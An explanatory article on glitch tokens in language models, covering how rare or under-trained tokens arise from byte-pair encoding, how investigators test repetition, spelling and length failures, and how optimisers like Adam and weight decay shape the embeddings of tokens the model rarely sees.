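# Explaining strange language-model behaviour triggered by a single rare input

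## Tokens, embeddings and what an explanation has to answer

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or words. Tokens are pieces of text, each with its own number, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A few of them, which researchers call glitch tokens, make a model behave abnormally when they appear in its input. The model may fail to copy the token on request, answer as if the user had typed some other word, or stop in mid-sentence, and nothing else in the prompt accounts for it. Any input that causes strange behaviour is called a trigger, so a glitch token is a trigger one token long.

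The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found it in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while working on an automatic search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen continuation (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). The search moves through the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. To see how that space was organised, they ran k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around a set number of centres. Most of the groups contained related words. But when they looked up the token nearest to each group's centre, they kept getting the same few strings, which had no connection with the group: " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "cloneembedreportprint".

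They found little about these strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT. They then switched to an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, whose settings they could control, and asked it to repeat each string, using a dozen slightly different wordings. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". The GPT-3 model answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and " guiActiveUn" with either "You are not a robot" or "You are a banana", about equally often.

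The clustering used the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an independent open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, but the replies came from ChatGPT and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) point out in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the embeddings of those last two models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the same 50,257 tokens, but that does not give them the same embeddings. When the two researchers put their requests to GPT-2 and GPT-J, neither of which had been trained to follow instructions, they got mostly blander evasions.

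OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models that still have glitch tokens. It gives an example that an ordinary user could hit. A model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but if the name is written without the space, it describes a game about building forts.

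### From text to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build such a tokenizer, developers take a sample of text and start with a vocabulary of single bytes, roughly single characters. They count how often each pair of neighbours occurs, join the most common pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and count again. In English text, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". The process stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To cut up new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes again and applies the merges, giving priority to those learned earliest, until none fits.

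GPT-2's token numbers roughly follow the order in which the tokens were merged. "GoldMagikarp" is token 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is token 43,453. Without the leading space, the same letters become two tokens, "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". With it, all eighteen characters reach the model as a single number, and nothing about 43,453 shows that the string contains "Gold". A model can learn how a token is spelled only from text in which the token occurred.

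### One token's way through the model

This example uses a toy model with four tokens and two embedding dimensions, compared with 768 dimensions in the smallest version of GPT-2. The token " qzx" represents an under-trained token, one in the vocabulary that appeared rarely or never in the training data.

| Token | Embedding | Logit after " cat" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 35% |
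| " sat" | (0, 2) | 1.6 | 52% |
| " the" | (−2, −2) | −2.8 | 1% |
| " qzx" | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 12% |

Suppose the text so far ends in " cat". The model looks up the embedding, (2, 0), and this starts the residual stream at that position: the running vector to which every layer adds its output. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position in the text, which the toy leaves out.) A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward layer computes on each position separately. If attention adds (0, 1) and the feed-forward layer adds (1, 3), the stream ends at

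(2, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4).

Before each layer, and once more at the end, comes layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The toy simply divides by the length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). GPT-2 computes

LN(x) = g · (x − μ)/σ + b,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and g and b are learned numbers, one pair for each dimension. (Subtracting the mean in two dimensions would leave almost nothing of the vector, hence the toy's shortcut.) Only the copy that goes into the layer changes size. The stream itself carries on as it was.

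Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Each token has a vector called an unembedding, and its score, or logit, is the dot product of that vector with the final normalised vector. For " sat" this is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. At temperature 0, the setting Rumbelow and Watkins used with GPT-3, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, here " sat".

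If the text ends in " qzx" instead, the last token's embedding is tiny, but normalisation scales it from (0.1, 0.1) to about (0.71, 0.71). The result is as long as any other normalised vector and points exactly halfway between " cat" and " sat". The first layer has no separate setting for unknown tokens, so it processes this vector like any other and adds the result to the stream, even though training never adjusted the embedding to mean anything.

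The toy model uses the same vector for a token's embedding and its unembedding. Such models have tied embeddings, which avoids storing a second large table of numbers. In an untied model, each token has two vectors that are updated separately. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), which surveys a wide range of open models, lists GPT-2, Gemma and Command R as tied, and GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral among the larger group that are untied. The difference matters a great deal for a token like " qzx", whose probability of 12 percent is far too high for a token that is never the right answer. Training will therefore push its logit down. In an untied model, that pressure falls only on the token's unembedding, but in a tied model it also changes the embedding, so an oddity on the input side may be a by-product of training the output.

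### How a token can be missing from the training text

Developers build the tokenizer separately, before training the model, usually on a smaller body of text. Ideally that text resembles the model's training data, but nothing in the procedure enforces this.

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" probably came from Reddit. In a tweet quoted in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023), Watkins identified it and several other glitch tokens as the names of users of r/counting, a forum whose members had by then counted to nearly five million. Byte-pair encoding merges character sequences that occur often, such as a name that heads a great many posts. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the text later used for training was more carefully selected and left such pages out. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but there is decent evidence for it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that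 a search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, found no occurrence of the token. Byte-pair encoding can only merge sequences that appear in its training text, so a tokenizer built on text like that could not have produced the token, although OpenWebText may differ from the original data.

A single file can permanently add a token to a model's vocabulary. For StarCoder2, a code model, the sources of such tokens can be checked because its developers published the text used to train the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo traced several long, under-trained tokens to one document that repeats a run of mock Latin to illustrate how long a Java variable name can be. They traced others, including "Ostschwizertütsch", to one file of solutions to a Wordle game in Swiss German dialects.

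A token can also be rare in the model's training data when the tokenizer was trained on matching text, because byte-pair encoding keeps shorter tokens after merging them into longer ones. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, so the shorter string became a token one step before the longer one absorbed it. The tokenizer now produces " TheNitrome" only when something other than "Fan" follows, which almost never happens. Ordinary words also leave behind rarely used tokens. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* counts 13 occurrences of " practition" as a token in OpenWebText, against 9,942 of " practitioner" and 14,646 of " practitioners". Developers can't simply delete these leftover tokens, because longer tokens may be built from them. When Tang and colleagues removed the merge that makes the glitch token "rastructure" in a Qwen model, the normal token "Infrastructure", which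 depends on that merge, split into three pieces.

A rough comparison by Land and Bartolo suggests how much each route contributes. They tested the likeliest under-trained tokens in each model by checking whether it could be brought to output them. Two pairs of models are worth putting side by side, since within each pair the second borrowed the first one's tokenizer (or, for OLMo, a tokenizer made for the first) and trained on other text:

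- With GPT-2's tokenizer, GPT-2 XL failed on 67 of 999 candidates and GPT-J on 200 of 999.
- With GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, GPT-NeoX failed on 10 of 993 and OLMo on 178 of 993.

GPT-NeoX is the cleanest case because its tokenizer and the model were trained on the same dataset. The token that failed most consistently in it was "FFIRMED", a leftover fragment. The models also differ in size and training details, so these figures cannot isolate the cause, but the model with a borrowed tokenizer does worse in both comparisons.

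The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails this test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. If GPT-2's training text lacked it as completely as OpenWebText does, then a token can be under-trained and still pass the test. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence for whether a token is under-trained, which depends on its training history, and whether it is a glitch token, which depends on what the model does with it.

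### Three questions

Someone who wants to explain a case like this is really asking three things:

1. Why is this token abnormal?
2. Why can the model not repeat it?
3. Why does it produce this output and not another?

In the toy model, the three questions concern different numbers. The first is how " qzx" came to have the vector (0.1, 0.1) and what that vector does when it enters the model. The second is why the logit of " qzx" is not the highest when it should be. The third is which other token has the highest logit instead.

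Rumbelow and Watkins suggested early on, as a possible and partial explanation, that the tokens had played very little part in training, so the model "doesn't know what to do" with them. The claim about training has held up well. But unfamiliarity alone does not stop a model from copying, since the same models repeat invented strings almost without error when the tokenizer cuts those strings into familiar pieces. Something more specific has to go wrong, and it could happen in several places. The embedding may not distinguish the token from its neighbours in embedding space, so its identity is lost at the input. The layers that normally copy a token forward may not work on a vector of this kind. Or the right information may reach the unembedding, which may still give another token a higher logit.

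In 2023, GPT-3 sometimes answered " Dragonbound" when asked to repeat the token "龍喚士", a name from a Japanese mobile game. " Dragonbound" is another glitch token from the same game, and when asked for it directly, the model answered "Deity". The first answer shows that the model could produce the string " Dragonbound", but this doesn't quite rule out a fault at the output. The model may have spelled the string out of smaller tokens, and an investigator would need the token IDs to tell, because the text of the reply looks the same either way.

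The second answer does not supply the third either. If the correct token cannot score highest, another token must, but that leaves tens of thousands of candidates. Models that fail on the same string also differ in which token they produce instead. A user in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", while text-davinci-002, an earlier relative, reliably gave "disperse". The two words are close in meaning, which hints that the models had something in common. ChatGPT's answer for " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406" in a couple of weeks, and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark. The string was the same throughout, so its absence from the training text cannot by itself have determined the reply.

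A mechanistic explanation of such behaviour identifies the parts of the model that cause it and how they combine. It also predicts what will happen in cases that were not used to build it, including those where one of the parts is altered. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) illustrate this standard in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, which examines another quirk, the disproportionate attention that transformers give to the first position in a text. They trace it in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components: a learned bias in the attention layer's queries (the vectors that determine where attention goes), the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position vector, and a structure in the attention keys (the vectors that queries are matched against). They tested this account by intervening on the model, using prose, mathematics and code.

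For glitch tokens, the first question already has an answer that predicts new cases. Land and Bartolo had no access to the internals of Anthropic's Claude models, but a tokenizer for Claude 2 was public. They searched it for long tokens contained in still longer ones, on the theory that these would be leftover fragments, and found candidates such as "CandidateFaciNum". Some of these caused trouble in Claude 2.1. None had any effect in the Claude 3 models, which is what the theory implies if Anthropic had changed the tokenizer, as its published code indicated. The method identifies strings that are likely to fail, but it doesn't predict what the model will say in their place.

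## Establishing what the trigger is and what it does

An investigation usually starts with a bug report that a model did something odd when someone typed a particular string. Investigators need to know which tokens the model received, and whether one of them reliably causes the behaviour, before they can explain it.

### Which tokens the model received

The first step is to run the exact prompt through the model's own tokenizer, because the characters around a string affect how it splits. ChatGPT once failed to repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks but succeeded without them. *Could you please repeat back the string 'rawdownload' to me?*, a forum exchange, explains why. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is the single token 30,905. After a space, it splits into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", so the model never receives the problem token.

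This check often works for closed models too, because a company can publish a tokenizer without publishing the model. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open models, describes a public tokenizer that extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. It also helps to turn the suspect token into text and tokenize that text again. If this gives a different number, ordinary typing can't produce the token. Land and Bartolo found over 200 such tokens in OLMo, made up of spaces and line breaks.

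The next step is to compare the string with a nearly identical one that the tokenizer splits differently. "Fortawesome" and "fort awesome" differ by one space, but only the version without the space contains the glitch token. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar pair from text-davinci-003. When asked about "The Nitrome", the model received the name of the game studio Nitrome as two tokens and answered sensibly, but it talked about curry when the space was removed.

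Adding a space can change a string's meaning as well as its tokens, so this is not a perfect control. Someone who can edit the token numbers directly can leave the text unchanged and replace the suspect token with smaller ones that spell it. Tang and colleagues did this with "fortawesome", and the answer about the icon library came back.

### Repetition, spelling and length

The most common test is to ask the model to repeat the string. Li and colleagues added spelling the string out and counting its characters, and Tang and colleagues use all three tests. They accept a repetition only if every byte matches, a spelling only if the characters are in the right order, and a count only if it is correct.

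Repetition and spelling tasks pick out different tokens. *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* separates tokens that ChatGPT has difficulty repeating from tokens that it repeats easily but cannot spell. Its search used only repetition, and it found proportionally far fewer of the second kind than an earlier search that also asked for spellings. *SmartyHeaderCode* reports a fair number of false positives in an automated search of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the model failed to repeat the string for some ordinary reason.

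The wording of the request matters as well. Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve templates with GPT-3 that all asked the model to repeat a string but differed in word order, the position of "please" and the type of quotation marks. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GlitchMiner* that a test with one prompt is fragile, and they count a token as a glitch token only if it fails with three different templates. Tang and colleagues vary the task itself in some tests, for example by asking the model to pull the string out of a sentence or choose it from a list. If a model can choose a token from a list but can't repeat it on request, it has some information about the token's identity.

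Each prompt needs several runs. GPT-3 often gave different replies to the same prompt when it contained one of these tokens, even at temperature 0, where a model should give the same reply every time. Rumbelow and Watkins rarely ran a prompt more than 15 times and expected there was a lot more to find.

The likely reason is rounding. On a shared server, the arithmetic can differ minutely from run to run, and this changes the reply only when two tokens have almost equal logits. There is some evidence that glitch tokens bring on such close races. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *GlitchMiner*, measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, using entropy:

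H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. The toy model's probabilities of 35, 52, 1 and 12 percent give about 1.45 bits, out of a maximum of 2 for four tokens. In all ten models that they tested, the average entropy was higher for glitch tokens than for normal ones.

Variation between runs is less of a problem when investigators run the model themselves. Tang and colleagues used open models with fixed settings and report that every token got the same classification each time. When the model runs on a company's server, it makes sense to record how often each reply occurs, since the same input may produce several different replies.

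### What the first tests found

Rumbelow and Watkins found 374 candidate tokens in a search they call somewhat ad hoc. They judged 133 of these "truly weird", using a working definition they admit is fuzzy. They called the other 241 "merely confused", meaning that ChatGPT or GPT-3 could readily reproduce them, but the two models could not both do so easily when the token stood alone. Most of these 241 were word fragments, such as "heastern" and "ribly".

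GPT-2 and GPT-J had not been trained to follow instructions, so the two researchers replaced the request with a three-shot prompt, which contains three solved examples. The prompt showed 'Turntable', ' expectation' and '215', each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ended with the test string and an arrow. The researchers tried 85 anomalous tokens and two sets of controls.

| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Random English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
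|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A failure to copy a string is stronger evidence that it is an anomalous token in GPT-J than in GPT2-small. GPT2-small failed on 79 percent of the anomalous tokens but also on 18 percent of ordinary words, so a failure is only about four times as likely for an anomalous token. GPT-J failed on 80 percent of the anomalous tokens and on none of the 200 controls. Even if its true failure rate on such controls were 1.5 percent, roughly the highest rate consistent with 200 successes, a failure would be about fifty times as likely for an anomalous token. All of these strings were in quotation marks, so the marks can't be what stops GPT-J from copying the anomalous tokens.

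The controls aren't ideal. A nonsense string usually splits into several familiar tokens, while each of the 85 is a single, often long, token. A better control would be a single token of the same length and kind, such as a variable name, that the model had seen often.

### How many glitch tokens there are

The number of tokens that count as under-trained depends almost entirely on the definition. Land and Bartolo write prompts that should make a model produce a given token, and confirm the token as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1 percent for every prompt. By this test, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary is under-trained. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 128,256 tokens are, or 0.4 percent. Land and Bartolo normally test only the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary, but this seems to miss few under-trained tokens. When they tested all the eligible tokens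 in OLMo, the total rose only slightly, to 191.

Tang and colleagues test every token in the vocabulary and call it a glitch token if it fails any of the three tasks. They also give the counts for narrower definitions:

| A glitch token is one that fails ... | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
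| repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have vocabularies of the same size, yet the broadest count for Llama 3.1 is about forty times Land and Bartolo's count for Llama 3. Tang and colleagues use a different test from Land and Bartolo. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30 percent and a wrong one 40 percent, it produces the wrong token at temperature 0, which Tang and colleagues count as a failure. It passes Land and Bartolo's test because the correct token's probability is far above their threshold. For the same reason, " SolidGoldMagikarp" can be hard for GPT-2 to repeat and still pass their test.

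The broad definition must include some tokens that fail only because the task is hard. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but 6,148 fewer glitch tokens, which suggests that greater ability alone removes many of them. The length task is the most doubtful, because language models are poor at counting letters, and between 15 and 29 percent of the glitch tokens in each model fail only that task. Tang and colleagues reply that a general inability to count can't explain the failures, because at least 80 percent of every vocabulary passes the length test. That is fair, but counting may be harder for long or unusual strings, however much the model was trained on them.

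They also checked whether the flagged tokens cause trouble in ordinary use. They sampled 2,000 of these tokens from each of five models and set three more practical tasks: answering a question about something with the token as its name, copying text exactly, and completing a name in code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7 percent of the tokens and passed all three on the rest.

### An early taxonomy and a faster search

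The broad definition goes back to Li and colleagues, who in 2024 made the first systematic survey. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, ran each experiment five times at temperature 0, and collected 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of them then sorted the replies into five symptoms:

- spelling mistakes, such as "werden" for "wurden";
- incapability, where the model says it can't do the task;
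- hallucinatory completion, an unrelated answer;
- question repetition, where it repeats part of the request or asks for the string again;
- random characters, in reply to tokens made of punctuation.

They also divided the tokens into five types by appearance: words run together, meaningless strings of letters, punctuation, mixtures of letters and punctuation, and tokens with characters outside the basic English set.

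The sorting was consistent, but the categories describe symptoms and explain little about their causes. "Wurden" is a common German word, so rarity is unlikely to be why a model gets it wrong. The example of incapability is GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, although the survey's definition excludes safety refusals. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of the text in large collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. In one of these, GPT-4's glitch tokens occurred 5.5 million times. Even if all 7,895 tokens had been GPT-4's, that would be an average of about 700 occurrences each, so many of them cannot be rare. The two Llama 2 models use the same tokenizer but had only a third of their glitch tokens in common.

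Testing a whole vocabulary was slow, often taking Li and colleagues more than a week, so later work looked for shortcuts. Land and Bartolo's shortlist comes from the model's weights. Wu and colleagues search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask it to repeat a token, write the beginning of its answer for it, and measure the entropy of its next prediction. Computing this for every token would be expensive, so they estimate it from a token they have already measured:

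Ĥ(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c).

Here c is the current token, t is a candidate, and e_c and e_t are their embeddings. The gradient ∇H(c) gives the rate at which entropy changes as e_c moves in each direction. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so each step of the search looks only at the 32 tokens nearest c. It tests the eight with the highest estimates using the three templates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and starts again.

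Across ten models, the first 2,000 tokens that this search picked included an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 83 for a clustering method by Li and colleagues. In Llama 2 7B the search found 532 and the ranking found 186, but in Qwen2.5 7B the ranking found slightly more. The search might also miss some glitch tokens because it relies on entropy. If a token always produced the same wrong word with high probability, its entropy would be low.

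### Cases that look alike

A strange word that keeps turning up in a model's replies may not be the trigger. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that " newcom" appeared in about 15 percent of the many thousands of replies they collected from GPT-3, but the triggers were the various tokens they had put in. " newcom" is an ordinary token, which the GPT models repeat without difficulty when asked, and GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of producing it unusually often.

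A planted trigger has an effect that someone deliberately trained into the model, for instance with many examples in which a certain string comes before a certain response. Because the model has seen the string often, it may well repeat, spell and count it correctly, so a token can pass all three tasks and still be a planted trigger. If the trigger is a single token, splitting it may remove the effect, just as with an under-trained token. Stronger evidence would come from the training data, or from a copy of the model saved before the suspected training. Many models also contain control tokens, such as markers for the start of a text, which have a special effect by design, so Wu and colleagues leave these out of their search.

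In July 2026, users found a trigger in Claude Opus 5 that contains no rare token. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reported that the words "see the below", followed by a dash on the next line, made the model write what looked like someone else's message. When asked where the text had come from, the model replied that the user had sent it. The wording could steer the result. For example, "see the math proof below" produced a proof. Hruss's explanation is that Claude was behaving like a base model, which has been trained only to continue text and not to act as an assistant, and was completing the input as if it were an unfinished prompt.

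Attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. One user got it about 70 percent of the time, but only after correcting the dash. Another failed more than thirty times on Claude's website, then succeeded through the developer interface. A third compared accounts on the same subscription and concluded that some could not show the effect at all, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled their requests differently. Some users in the thread suspected that confusion about who was speaking caused the effect. Others noticed that many of the invented messages concerned mental illness or flattery, and thought they came from safety training. Hruss replied that people are more likely to post such examples than recipes. The user who saw almost nothing else had nearly always typed "see the transcript below", which may have affected the results. Tang and colleagues cite this thread as evidence of glitch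 tokens in Opus 5, but "see", "the" and "below" are extremely well-trained tokens, so the cause must involve the combination of tokens.

Some strange output has no trigger in the input. If the behaviour continues after the suspect string is removed, the string was not the cause. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that ChatGPT wrote nonsense to many users in February 2024 because faulty low-level code was producing wrong numbers on certain hardware. Models can also get stuck repeating themselves. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about a thousand times during a long session, and the reply describes this as a known problem that had also affected other models. *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking* describes similar repetition of an exclamation mark. Neither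 user knew of an input that would reliably cause the repetition.

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report of an "infinite token repetition loop". This is weak evidence of a glitch token, because models also fall into loops without any rare input. Their evidence for GPT-5 is much better. In a 2025 test, the model was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similarity in meaning suggests that the model had learned something about the token during training.

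### The trouble with a single trigger

Suppose tests show that one token reliably makes one model misbehave. Running 12 prompts 15 times each gives 180 replies, enough to describe the token's effect quite precisely. But the replies provide very little evidence about the cause, because they all involve the same token, and every property of that token is present whenever the failure occurs. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is long, contains three capital letters, starts with a space and comes from a username. Without data on other tokens, any of these properties could be the explanation.

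An unusual property of a single trigger can easily mislead an investigator, because the trigger may have it by chance. If an investigator checks 20 unrelated properties, each of which one token in ten has, a single trigger has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one of them. Three unrelated triggers have only about a 2 percent chance of all having at least one of these properties in common.

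A large set of cases also lets someone form an explanation on some and test it on the rest, for example by splitting Rumbelow and Watkins's 133 tokens in half. Tang and colleagues also hold back prompts, using separate ones to choose a repair, check it, confirm it and measure the final result. In Qwen3.8-27B, between 1 and 2 percent of the glitch tokens had a repair that passed every earlier stage but failed the last one. When there is only one trigger, the prompts that revealed the problem are a particularly poor test of any explanation, because they were noticed for producing something strange.

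An investigator can build a small comparison set for one token from its neighbours in embedding space, other models with the same tokenizer, and tokens that share fragments of the same string. Rumbelow and Watkins found families of such tokens, including "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint". Tokens in a family probably come from the same source text, so three of them are weaker evidence than three unrelated tokens. It is harder to say which inputs are related to "see the below". One user found that the phrase rarely triggers the behaviour on its own, and no list exists of other ordinary phrases that have the same effect.

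## What training does to a token the model rarely sees

Explaining how a token's absence from the training text affects a model requires identifying which parameters end up different because of it. Each token has two vectors of its own, the embedding and the unembedding. In an untied model, training adjusts an absent token's unembedding at every step but gives its embedding no information.

### The unembedding moves at every step

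During training, a model predicts the next token in samples of text, and a loss measures how wrong each prediction was. The usual loss is −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An optimiser then changes each of the model's numbers a little, using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases.

The logit of token i is z_i = w_i · h, where w_i is its unembedding and h is the final state, the normalised vector at the end of the last layer. Writing out the probability p_t in terms of logits turns the loss into

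L = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The second term rises with z_i at a rate of exactly p_i. The first term matters only for the correct token, where it contributes −1. So the loss changes with z_i at the rate p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since z_i in turn changes with w_i at the rate h, the gradient is

∂L/∂w_i = (p_i − y_i) h.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) gives this derivation and credits the result to earlier work by Biś and colleagues. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters. This update moves the correct token's unembedding towards h and every other token's unembedding away from h, in proportion to the probability the model gave that other token.

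In the toy model, the final state h was (0.6, 0.8) and the correct token was " sat". With a learning rate of 1, far larger than any real one, a single step adds 0.48h to the unembedding of " sat" and subtracts 0.35h from those of " cat", 0.12h from " qzx" and 0.01h from " the". The unembedding of " qzx" goes from (0.1, 0.1) to about (0.03, 0.00), and its logit for the same h drops from 0.14 to 0.02.

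For a token that is never correct, y_i is always 0, so every step is a push away. After T steps of SGD its unembedding is

w_i(T) = w_i(0) − η Σ_t p_i(t) h(t).

The unembeddings of two absent tokens start as different random vectors, but training subtracts nearly the same sum from both. Once that sum is large compared with the starting vectors, the two unembeddings point in nearly the same direction. The sum can grow this large because the final states in it have a good deal in common; if they pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel. In GPT-2, for instance, the last layer normalisation adds the same learned vector b to every final state, so each token's logit includes a constant, b · w_i, whatever the text. Land and Bartolo likewise interpret the shared direction of unused tokens as a constant component of the residual stream that reliably produces very negative logits.

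Under SGD, the push is proportional to p_i, so it weakens as the token's probability falls. At a probability of one in a million, the push is scaled down by a factor of a million. Most developers, however, train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the gradients are tiny but always have the same sign, the division brings the update back to full size. This continues until the gradients fall below a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor.

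*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyzes the extreme case, sign descent, which ignores the size of the gradient. In a simplified model with one adjustable number per token, sign descent lowers the logit of a token absent from the training data by exactly the learning rate, η, at every step, without end. Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred. The typical probability of an absent token ended at about one in 730,000 with SGD and about one in 800 billion with Adam.

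A token that occurs now and then also gets some steps in the other direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, a 2021 paper, divides the gradient on a rare token's vector into a pull towards contexts where that token is correct, a push away from contexts where a common token is correct, and a push away from contexts where another rare token is correct. Switching off the push from common tokens reduced the model's perplexity on rare tokens, a measure of how badly it predicts them, to just over a tenth of its value with the push left on.

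SGD would eventually balance these influences at the right probability, but Adam does not. Its divisor is largest just after the token has occurred, which shrinks the upward step, and then declines through the long gap that follows, which enlarges the downward ones. Kar measures the imbalance by

κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB),

where q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in each training batch, and β₂ sets how long Adam's running average lasts. If the token occurs at regular intervals, its probability settles at a fraction of its true frequency, approximately κ/(2(e^(κ/2) − 1)). Take a token that makes up one in a billion of the training text, with batches of four million tokens and β₂ = 0.95. Then κ is 12.5, and the model gives the token only about 1 percent of the probability it should have.

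In Kar's simulations, the bias was even worse when rare tokens arrived at random. But the formula assumes that training lasts long enough to reach a balance, which may never happen for a token seen only a few times. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models.

### The embedding has nothing to learn from

The model uses a token's embedding only when the token is in the text. If the token never appears during training, changing its embedding cannot change the loss, so the embedding's gradient is exactly zero. If nothing else changed it, the embedding would finish training as the same random vector it started as.

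Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at each step to discourage large values. In its most common form, it replaces an unused embedding e by

(1 − ηλ) e,

where λ is the strength of the decay. After T steps, the fraction of the original length that remains is (1 − ηλ)^T, or roughly exp(−ηλT). With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3 and about 5 percent remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. If it fell in a straight line to zero, its average would be half as large and about 22 percent of the length would remain.

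The embedding keeps the direction of its random initialisation because every coordinate shrinks by the same factor. Layer normalisation then largely undoes the shrinking before the first layer uses the vector, as it did for " qzx". However, anything else in the residual stream, such as GPT-2's position vector, now has more weight relative to the token.

Land and Bartolo found that developers handle weight decay on embeddings in at least three ways. The first version of OLMo had no decay on its embeddings. OLMo v1.7 did, and the embeddings of its absent tokens are close to zero. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affected only the weights in use at a given step, so it never reached the embedding of an absent token. These choices can also matter for rare tokens. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay makes language models neglect low-frequency tokens.

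We can roughly estimate from Adam's update rule how many occurrences it takes to move a token's embedding away from its starting point. When a token appears once after a long absence, Adam spreads the resulting update over many steps. With common settings (β₁ = 0.9 for momentum and β₂ = 0.95), the total is about 5.8 learning rates per coordinate, however large the gradient was. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is 0.0017. If coordinates start at around 0.02, about a dozen occurrences that all push the same way would move them as far as their original size. It takes more occurrences if each gradient is so small that the constant in Adam's divisor dominates, which may happen in very large batches.

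Even the input embeddings of common tokens change slowly at first. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) followed an untied OLMo model with a billion parameters through its first 20,000 steps. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and its starting value, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.87 for the embeddings and 0.56 for the unembeddings. After 10,000 steps, the lengths of the embeddings were still clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0, for common and rare tokens alike. An absent token therefore doesn't stand out by its length until later in training.

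### When one vector does both jobs

In a tied model, each token has one vector for both input and output, and its gradient is the sum of an input part and an output part. If a token never appears in the training data, the input part is zero, but the output part still updates the vector at every step. Training therefore moves the vector from its starting value to one that gives the token a low logit. When someone types the token, that same vector enters the first layer.

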